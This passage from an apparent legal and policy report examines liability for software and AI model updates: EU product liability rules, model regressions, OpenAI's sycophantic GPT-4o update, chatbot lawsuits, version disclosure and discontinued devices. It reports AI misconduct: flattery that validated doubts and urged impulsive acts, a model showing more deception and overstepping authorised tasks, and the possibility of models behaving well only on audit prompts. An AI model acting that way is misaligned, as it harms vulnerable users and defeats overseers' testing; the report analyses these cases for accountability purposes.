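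The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage (Article 10(2)). A wristband that stayed silent after a heavy fall might count as an obvious malfunction, but the case is less clear if the wearer slid slowly from a chair. If a defect or its link to her injury is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, Marta needs to show only that it is likely (Article 10(4)). The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

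The maker has few defences left. It cannot argue that the defect arose after the launch, because the fault came from its own update to a product it still controls. It can try to prove that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time (Article 11(1)(e)). Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a maker succeeded with that defence. The defence would be especially weak here, because testing the new software on recorded falls would have revealed the problem.

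The court may reduce Marta's compensation if she was partly at fault, for example if she wore the band loosely despite clear instructions (Article 13). A neighbour's failure to help after hearing her call would not reduce what the maker owes her.

### If the subscription had lapsed

Now suppose the update was sound, but Marta's bank card expired in February and the service stopped in March. The maker sent two emails, which she did not read. The wristband still showed the time and looked the same.

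The maker would argue that the product was not defective, because it did what everyone understands a subscription to do. Courts must consider the product's presentation (Article 7(2)(a)), and this maker advertised a monthly service. Marta would answer that the test is what the public may expect of a safety device. The maker sold it to elderly people, whose specific needs count under Article 7(2)(h), and some of them will predictably miss an email about a bank card. Recital 31 also treats lapses of concentration as foreseeable.

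It is also unclear how Article 11(2) would apply. It covers defects due to a related service or to a lack of updates needed for safety, and a service that the maker has deliberately stopped may not fit either description. Marta could avoid this problem by arguing that the wristband was defective from launch, because the maker designed it to stop protecting people without any visible sign. The defence about later defects would then be irrelevant.

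Article 15 would not decide the case either. It would void a clause denying all liability after a missed payment, but only if the court first found the product defective. The maker could also ask for its liability to be reduced because Marta let the payment lapse.

Marta's claim would probably depend most on how the wristband behaves when inactive. If it went blank or announced aloud each morning that fall detection was off, her claim would be weak. If it looked normal, she would have a reasonable case, though her compensation might be reduced. In&motion falls somewhere between these cases because of the red lights on the In&box. The articles do not mention lapsed subscriptions, so the courts will have to decide.

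### Duties that do not wait for an injury

The product liability directive entitles injured people to compensation but gives no one a right to an update. Schmidt-Kessel thinks it in effect creates a duty to maintain safety, because a maker that fails to send a necessary update will have to pay for the resulting injuries. He also asks why the German bill offers no preventive remedy for products that are meant to protect people. If Marta learned in March that her wristband was failing to detect falls, the directive would not help her until she was hurt.

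Consumer contract law would help her sooner. Directive (EU) 2019/770, on digital content and services, requires traders to tell consumers about the updates needed to keep a service in line with the contract, and to supply them. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract. Directive (EU) 2019/771 creates a similar duty for goods with built-in software. It falls on the seller, so a shop may have to supply updates that only the maker can write. A consumer who ignores an update after a clear explanation of the consequences generally loses the right to complain about the resulting fault.

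Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 also restricts changes that go beyond keeping the service in conformity. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the trader must explain it clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually end the contract free of charge within 30 days. Marta could use these rules to demand a repair or a lower price, or to end the contract, but they would not by themselves entitle her to compensation for her kidney damage.

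Schmidt-Kessel expects the new liability rules to affect these contracts too. Lawyers have disagreed about how long buyers of connected goods can expect security updates. He argues that because makers can be held liable for a long time, consumers will reasonably be able to expect updates for much longer than some lawyers have proposed.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. According to Lutz Abel's *Whitepaper EU Digitalstrategie* (2026), it covers a product's whole life cycle. In October 2026 a committee of the German parliament approved the bill to implement the act in Germany, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026). The act deals with protection against attackers, so it would do little about an update that set the wrong threshold for detecting a fall.

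The AI Act comes closest to a recall law for software. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to monitor how it performs in use. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Disabling a faulty system can protect people, but it would also remove Marta's protection, so the provider would need to tell her at once.

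These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. If Marta's wristband counted as a medical device that an outside body must assess, the duty to correct it would begin four months after her fall.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can act against a dangerous model before anyone sues, as NHTSA can with a car. But the fine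 doesn't go to injured users, who would still have to seek compensation under the product liability directive or national law.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product liability directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Another 12 had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

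Germany has also finished implementing the directive since then. Its parliament passed a new product liability act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria closed its public consultation only on 12 November, and no government bill had reached its parliament by 4 December. A person injured in a country that is late generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

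National laws will also differ slightly. Finland will deny makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions in Article 10(4), though Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead claimants to choose the country with the most favourable rules.

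### Complaints from both sides

German business has objected to the cost. In *Product liability extended*, the national chambers of commerce (DIHK) point to the lack of a liability cap and the new disclosure duties, and expect more lawsuits. They told the Bundestag that collective actions, outside funding for lawsuits and incomplete rules on the burden of proof would put Germany at a disadvantage.

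Uncapped liability is a burden for a small software company because one mistake can reach all its users at once. But excluding pure financial loss removes much of the danger. A faulty update to a fall detector could injure hundreds of people, but the maker would not have to pay for every business disruption that followed. Wagner told parliament that these complaints came too late, because Germany has to implement the directive and cannot correct it.

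From the consumer side, Schmidt-Kessel objected that the German bill excluded property and data that employees use for work. Wagner criticised a related gap. If a defective product causes a crash, the owner of a damaged family car can claim under the new rules, but the owner of a damaged delivery van used only for business cannot. He doubted that EU law would let Germany close the gap by itself.

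Wagner also found a contradiction in the directive. Under Article 7(1), a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective. Under Article 10(2), breaking a mandatory safety rule creates only a presumption of a defect, which the maker can rebut. If Marta's fall-detecting wristband broke such a rule, it would be defective under Article 7(1), but under Article 10(2) the maker could still argue that it was safe. Wagner thinks the EU's highest court will have to decide between the two provisions.

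## What does a developer owe when an update changes an AI model?

American courts have not yet decided what the developer of an AI model owes its users when an update makes the model worse for them. Strict liability may depend on whether a model that stays on the developer's computers counts as a "product", and judges have disagreed about similar software. There is still a strong case for some duty, because an update can harm people without their noticing, and often only the developer knows that anything has changed.

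### Why an update breaks things that used to work

The maker of Marta's wristband moved one threshold and could test how the wristband then responded to slow falls. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has no separate setting for each behaviour. Retraining adjusts the same internal values that produce every answer, so a change meant to improve coding may also alter how the model responds to questions about chest pain. Developers also change their systems without retraining, by rewriting the model's standing instructions, adjusting safety filters or sending requests to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if the developer doesn't disclose which version it affected and when it took effect.

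An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail tasks it used to solve. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models, which anyone can download. Average accuracy rose in all five of their main comparisons, by 4 to 20 percentage points, yet every newer model failed some tasks its predecessor had solved. On a set of 164 programming tasks, the older models solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8%. The researchers made each model pick its most likely next word at every step, so it always gave the same answer to the same question and chance can't explain the losses.

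Some of the new errors were elementary. In one school problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each to 15 students who pay $15. The older model gave the right weekly total, $7,425. The newer one answered $2,925, the total for Saturday and just one weekday.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that might predict which answers an update would break, such as the new model's confidence or how far the two versions disagreed. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. They tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but only one of the trials they describe in detail gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Their signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which developers of hosted models do not give customers.

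These were small models from 2023 to 2025, much weaker than the ones most people now use, and larger models may lose less. But *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same pattern in models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Newer versions got some cases wrong that older ones had got right, even where overall accuracy improved. Minor updates within one generation were steadier than major ones, and the size of the losses depended partly on how the instructions were worded.

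*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that grade student essays on a hosted platform. All five version changes it tested shifted how harshly the model marked, by more than chance would explain. The shifts differed in size and direction, even between successive versions from one developer. A school that had set its pass mark using the old version would have to set it again, and could not predict whether to raise or lower it.

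### Users who had learned the old errors

People who work with an AI system learn where it fails and check those cases themselves. If a more accurate version fails on different cases, they may miss its errors.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with a game. Paid online workers decided whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted correct advice earned 4 cents, and one who accepted wrong advice lost 16. Players could also work out the answer themselves, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

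After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it introduced new kinds, they did worse than players who kept the less accurate version throughout.

The payoffs explain why. A player who knew the old errors perfectly would earn $3.20 per 100 objects. In the extreme case, if all the new errors fell among objects on which the player had learned to trust the system, the same habits would earn 20 cents. The game was artificial, with high penalties and a pattern simple enough to learn in minutes, but it resembles real work in which a wrong decision does far more harm than a right one does good. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who trusts a system's predictions about elderly patients, unaware that an update has made the system more accurate overall but moved its errors to those patients.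 They also mention Tesla's over-the-air updates to Autopilot.

They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also gets right. In one test they trained a simple statistical model to predict hospital deaths from 200 records, then trained another on 5,000. The second was clearly more accurate overall but kept only 40% of the first one's correct predictions. Few real updates would involve such a large jump in data. More usefully, they found that penalising new errors during training made updates much more compatible, often with little loss of accuracy at first. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tuned this penalty to individual users and got further gains that were modest on average but very large for a few.

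A developer accused of releasing a defective update may argue, correctly, that some breakage is unavoidable. But the developer partly controls how much occurs, so an injured user could argue that a more compatible update was a reasonable alternative design. The evidence that developers can limit breakage comes from studies of simple prediction systems, none of which showed that the method works for a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

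Users are also poor at noticing when a model gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that people often keep trusting a system after an update has lowered its performance, and a finding that simply telling users the model has changed can help restore trust after a failure. A short notice is therefore useful even when the developer cannot say which answers have become worse, because it gives the doctor a reason to start checking again.

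### OpenAI's four-day update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The new version was excessively agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

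OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

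OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

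OpenAI's tests missed the problem for related reasons. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results, released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

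Users may praise a chatbot that agrees with them too much, rather than complain as they would about a failed brake. A developer that relies on user approval to find faults will therefore miss some of the most harmful ones. Makers of connected products usually hear about problems quickly, but this advantage is weaker when customers like the defect.

A lawyer for an injured user would emphasise the testers' doubts, which are evidence of what the company knew, or should have known, before release. OpenAI could reply that a vague feeling among a few testers is weak evidence against several good measurements, and that it reversed the update within days. That defence seems fair for the first weekend, but it would be much less convincing if the same thing happened again.

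OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It acknowledged that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

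The rollback was more complete than most car recalls, because every user got the old version back. But a better answer the following week would not help someone who had already quit a job or cut off a relative on the model's encouragement. A public blog post reaches few such people. Under Section 10, the questions would be whether OpenAI could identify those who needed a warning and whether a warning was worth the burden of giving it. The company knew which accounts had used the model that weekend and could have put a short notice in the app for almost nothing. It is much less clear whether a few days of flattery posed a "substantial risk of harm", and a notice to hundreds of millions of people would have taken up a lot of their attention. OpenAI could have targeted the notice better by limiting it to users who had discussed their health or a crisis, but it would have had to search private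 conversations to find them.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a release over the kind of concern it had overridden in 2025. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This suggests that behaviour can now block a release, as OpenAI had promised. Holding back the model also made existing users no less safe, since they kept the one they had. But OpenAI set the standard itself and judged whether the model met it.

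### Is a hosted model a product?

Strict liability and most post-sale duties apply to companies that sell or distribute products. A hosted model resembles a service in that users receive its answers but not the model itself. It also resembles a product, because the developer designs it once and supplies the same model to millions of people who cannot inspect it.

The leading ruling concerns Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after using it, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports that she treated the chatbot as a product. She did so for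 claims about defects in the "app rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Bosman, Park and Robinson, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project said Google also remained in the case because Garcia had adequately alleged that it gave the app significant help while knowing of the dangers.

Conway's distinction between expression and design is easy to apply to a missing age check. It is harder to apply to an update that makes a model more sycophantic, because the harm comes through sentences, which look like expression, but the cause was an engineering decision about how to score answers in training. It is probably better to treat a single bad answer as expression, and a tendency that one training change produced across millions of conversations as design. European law has a similar difficulty with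 its exclusion of information, but no court in Europe or America seems to have settled how either rule applies to an update.

In California the trend is less favourable to plaintiffs. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young people. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports with regret that the court in that case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, declined to extend product liability to social media platforms. The decision matters because many suits against OpenAI are in California's courts. Plaintiffs there can respond that ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas a social network mostly distributes what other people write.

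The verdict also suggests that plaintiffs can win even if the AI isn't classified as a product. Design and warning claims already resemble negligence claims, so the classification matters more for whether the company owes a duty at all. A product seller plainly owes one to people whom a defect may injure, while a service provider has more room to argue that it doesn't. OpenAI has made that kind of argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, brought by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. It has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

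Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define them as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. Courts would still have to decide when a change in a model's behaviour makes the model defective.

### Suits over weakened safeguards

*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closest to testing that. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by the law firm Edelson PC, claims defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and unfair business practices.

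The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's safeguards twice. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, it refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, the family alleges, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. On 12 February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold.

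The two changes raise different legal questions. The first came months before Adam started using ChatGPT regularly, so for him it was part of how OpenAI had designed the product. The second took effect while he was already confiding in ChatGPT, so a claim based on it is about an update. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o played no part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

A plaintiff making a design claim usually has to identify a safer alternative, and the Raines can point to a rule that OpenAI had already used. This is an advantage of suing over a removed safeguard, and it gives developers a reason to record why they remove one.

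OpenAI could reply that the old rule was not safer. A flat refusal may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, and a model that continues the conversation may be more likely to persuade them to get help. If so, the change may have protected many users and endangered a few, as a new crash-detection algorithm might. A court would need to know how people in distress fared under each rule, and OpenAI is most likely to have that evidence. The rise in Adam's messages after February doesn't settle which rule was safer, because someone whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway.

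OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It also said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the family had quoted selectively from the chats. OpenAI can cite the referrals as proof that its safeguards kept working, but the family can argue that a system that had detected signs of danger a hundred times should have done something other than continue.

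No court has tested these claims yet. On 3 February 2026 a judge combined 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into a coordinated proceeding, although the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also halted any challenge to the plaintiffs' claims until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December 2026, the proceeding seems to have produced no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

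Another of the coordinated suits concerns an upgrade. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of their 23-year-old son after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Other cases concern people who never used the product. The estate of Suzanne Adams, who had not agreed to any terms of use, is suing in state court over a murder-suicide in which her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her. His own estate is suing in federal court, where a judge allowed both cases to continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

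State governments have largely avoided the product question. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, and also of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. A claim about misleading statements depends on what the company told the public, so it should not matter whether a chatbot is a product. Updates make such statements risky because a safety claim that was true of one version may be false of the next.

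### What business customers can hold on to

Businesses that build on a hosted model reach it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. They can usually request either a fixed version, which often has a date in its name, or an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. A fixed version is supposed to stay the same until the developer retires it.

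Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine developers in 2026 and found that the practice varies widely.

| Practice | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer names that include a date or version | 9 |
| Keep public release notes | 8 |
| Document a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 |
| Publish which fixed version each alias points to | 2 |
| Mark safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
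| Let outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one the developer tested | 0 |

Release notes mostly cover launches and prices, and fewer than half of the developers document changes in how an existing version behaves. Chatbot users get less information than businesses do. None of the seven developers that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses which fixed version the chatbot runs.

The model behind an alias can change a lot while the name stays the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek published those changes, but researchers have also found large shifts by testing a model at different times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance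 of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also describes an earlier study that compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 and found large changes on several tasks. As a control, that study asked the same version the same questions twice and found disagreement of only 2.8% and 7.0%.

Even a fixed version of a model may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports how strongly GPT-4o, acting as a judge, shaped another AI agent's preferences. The effect was large in all eight runs in May 2026, but exactly zero in all eight in June, with the same dated version and procedure. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. An update is possible, but an effect that vanishes completely could also mean that some step in the experiment had stopped working.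 One small case also cannot show that developers alter versions they call fixed.

A customer could not prove whether the model had changed, because the model name returned with each answer is the developer's own statement. Abraham and Bucknall point out that better methods already exist. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents, so a customer can check later that nothing has changed. Together AI, another host, publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. A developer could provide the same information without revealing how its model works.

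Contracts can also discourage outsiders from checking models. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing use. Cohere, the Canadian developer with the highest percentage score for transparency, explicitly forbids access for benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight. Without it, outsiders would have to trust developers to follow any rule requiring them to disclose changes.

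### Which changes should a developer have to report?

A duty to announce every change would bury customers in notices, as with connected products generally. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger:

- If a change shifts the model's abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability, the developer would have to repeat its full safety evaluation.
- If the model's answers to a large standard set of prompts drift too far, the developer would have to update its documentation.
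- If the developer changes another part of the system, such as a filter or the standing instructions, it would have to record and disclose the change within a fixed time.

NHTSA's recall rules apply to safety defects, so Tesla could avoid filing by calling an update an improvement. Under these triggers, a developer would have to report a shift in behaviour whether or not it thought the shift was dangerous. That would have covered the GPT-4o update if the standard prompts had tested for flattery. The prompts might not have done so, since OpenAI's own tests didn't check for it.

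Developers could also train a model to behave steadily on the standard prompts while it drifted elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Their thresholds are only illustrations, so someone would still have to decide how much drift matters. A shift of two points may be trivial in a tool that drafts emails but serious in one that calculates drug doses. That is a good reason to require developers to give notice of many changes but leave the judgment about danger partly to customers who know how the model is used.

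### Who has to test the tool again?

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that uses a rented model to flag dangerous drug combinations in patients' notes. In this invented example, the old version of the model gets 470 of 500 test notes right and the new version gets 480. The new version corrects 25 of the old version's errors but gets 15 notes wrong that the old version got right. A nurse who has learned to double-check the kinds of notes the old version got wrong will now waste effort on the 25 and may miss the 15 new errors.

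The toolmaker should find those 15, because it knows what the hospital uses the tool for and which errors could kill a patient, while the developer may have thousands of customers whose uses it has never seen. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses adopt each model update only after it passes automatic checks, as programmers do with a new version of a software component. A person would review any update that failed.

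This works only if the toolmaker can delay the update. *Test Before You Deploy* notes that a hosted service may change its model, its safety rules or its equipment while the customer's connection stays the same. The toolmaker cannot test a change it does not know about, or go back to an old version it can no longer access. The developer should therefore owe business customers advance notice, a description of what changed, and a fixed version that stays available long enough for them to test its replacement.

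If the developer provides these and the toolmaker still builds a medical device on an alias, the toolmaker should bear most of the blame for a bad update. The developer should bear most of it after changing a version it had promised to keep fixed. Dividing blame this way need not limit the patient's rights. Under the new European rules, for example, an injured patient may be able to sue both companies, which can then argue between themselves about who pays.

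Testing by the toolmaker has limits, however. If the new version makes a fatal error in one note out of 1,000, a test on 500 notes has about a 61% chance of missing it. Small companies may not even have 500 good test cases, and when thousands of customers retest separately after each update, they duplicate much of the work. A developer could reduce both problems by letting customers submit test cases in advance and running them on every new version before release. It would then know which customers an update was about to hurt, and could less easily claim later that the damage was unforeseeable.

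Fixed versions are also risky because they preserve old flaws. A developer that discovers its model gives lethal advice would find it hard to defend leaving the model unchanged for customers who chose stability. An emergency change without the usual notice should be acceptable then, provided the developer tells customers at once so that they can switch the tool off until they have checked it. Keeping old versions running also takes up computers that the developer could use for newer models, and hosts retire the same version at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. The maker of a hospital tool could therefore have had 143 more days to move to another model if it had rented Claude 3 Haiku from Amazon instead of Anthropic.

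## What does a company owe people who depend on a feature it withdraws?

Developers of hosted models withdraw a feature whenever they retire a version that people still use. No general American rule sets how long a company must keep such a service running for customers who continue to pay. The closest rule is an older one in tort law, which covers people who start to protect someone else and then do it badly or stop.

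### Starting to protect someone

Section 323 of the American Law Institute's previous Restatement of torts covers anyone who provides a service, paid or free, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person. They are liable for physical harm that results from their lack of reasonable care if that lack of care increased the risk or the person was hurt because they relied on the service. A Pennsylvania court quoted the section in *DeJesus v. Liberty Mutual Insurance*, a case about an insurer's role in workplace safety.

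Section 323 does not require a company to keep a protective service running. If the company withdraws the service carefully and leaves customers no worse off than before it started, it seems to owe them nothing more under that section. If it stops without warning, it may be liable to customers who kept relying on the service.

The company must also have started to provide the protection. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), a couple had told their son that there would be no alcohol at a teenage party in their home. Guests allegedly drank anyway, and the family of a boy who died sued the couple. The Illinois Supreme Court found no undertaking because the couple had done nothing to carry out their stated intention. In Kansas, according to *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, a shop need not warn or shelter customers from storms they may meet on the way home. A company that never provides protection is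 therefore safer in court than one that provides it for three years and then drops it.

The rule fits a subscription in some ways, since it applies to paid services and covers the company's conduct after the sale. But it is hard to decide what "worse off" means. If In&motion ended its service tomorrow, each rider would be without an airbag, as he was before he subscribed. A rider would therefore do better to argue reliance, for example that he would otherwise have bought a rival's vest. In&motion would answer that its terms let it stop at any time, but that answer is weaker if the company advertised continuing protection and then ended it quietly.

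Clear notice largely defeats a reliance claim. A rider who had two months to buy another vest, and crashes without one, can hardly say he was still counting on the old one. If he never learned of the withdrawal, his claim is much stronger.

According to *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, Kansas courts have also adopted Section 324A, which extends the rule to third persons, including those harmed because someone else relied on the service. Suppose a daughter pays for her mother's fall-detecting wristband and therefore stops phoning her every evening. If the maker ends the service without telling either of them, the mother could base a claim on her daughter's reliance as well as her own.

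### Implants that outlived their support

Users of the Argus II retinal implant could not simply buy a replacement. Second Sight Medical Products, a Los Angeles company, made the implant, which gave some blind people a crude view of light and dark. More than 350 people received one, and Second Sight began phasing it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

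Second Sight wanted to concentrate on a brain implant instead, and in 2020 it nearly ran out of money. Ross Doerr, an Argus user, told IEEE Spectrum that the company had not contacted any patients after that. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that Jeroen Perk's processing unit broke in November 2020, leaving him with "no vision, no Argus, and no support".

Another user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in the New York subway and was about to go down some stairs when her implant beeped and shut down, according to a passage from the investigation that Science Friday published. The shutdown may have been unrelated to the phase-out, but it shows why suddenly losing a device can be more dangerous than never having had it, because a person who has used an implant for four years may move through a station differently from one who expects to see nothing.

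Under the undertaking rule, Second Sight could argue that a patient with a broken unit is only as blind as he was before the operation. The patient could reply that he had surgery and rehabilitation because he relied on the product working, and that the failed implant is still in his eye. His claim is stronger than the rider's. But section 323 requires physical harm, so losing artificial sight might not be enough unless a court treated the loss as a bodily injury or the patient was hurt in a fall.

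Second Sight raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021, after it had dropped the implant, according to BioEdge. That weakens the best excuse a company can have for not making repairs, which is a lack of money. If it had set aside $10,000 per patient (an invented figure) for spare parts and technicians, the total for 350 patients would have been $3.5 million, or about 6% of what it raised. Investors who were paying for a brain implant might have objected, so such a reserve would need to exist before a company gets into trouble. A regulator could require one as a condition of selling an implant.

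In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg used the case to ask what a company owes when its device becomes part of a person. A sensible answer is that the company should owe more when the feature is harder to replace. A rider can replace a vest in a week, while a patient may need another operation, if a suitable device exists.

### How long will it last?

Customers could plan for a withdrawal if companies gave an end date at the time of sale, but few do. For the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff checked 184 connected products for one, across 64 categories that included smoke detectors, medical alert systems, glucose monitors and hearing aids. They spent up to three minutes on each product's own web page, then up to three more on a Google search.

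Of the 184 product pages, 163 (88.6%) had no information about how long software support would last. Some of the other 21 were vague, with phrases such as "lifetime technical support". Google searches found information for another 43 products, often elsewhere on the maker's site. For the remaining 120 products, nearly two-thirds of the total, neither the product page nor Google provided the information.

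Even a clear promise could be wrong. One product page offered "lifetime" support, but the maker's support page showed that security updates had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary gave a support period of three to six months, which was actually the battery life.

The staff didn't open manuals or warranties, so some makers may have given a date there. But the staff chose products largely from reviewers' lists of recommended models, and lesser-known brands may well disclose less. The figures measure what an ordinary buyer would find, which is the right test for a disclosure rule.

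The study created no new duty, but FTC staff suggested that existing law might already apply to some of these omissions. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act requires makers who offer a written warranty on products costing more than $15 to describe clearly what it covers. Staff also suggested that advertising a feature and then failing to send the updates that keep it working could be deceptive or unfair under the FTC Act.

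If the law required companies to give an end date for support, a cautious company would promise two years even if it expected to provide ten, and a nervous buyer might throw away a working smoke detector after two. A minimum date that the company could move later but not earlier would reduce this problem. It would also have helped an Argus II patient decide whether to have the surgery, although it would be little help once the company ran out of money.

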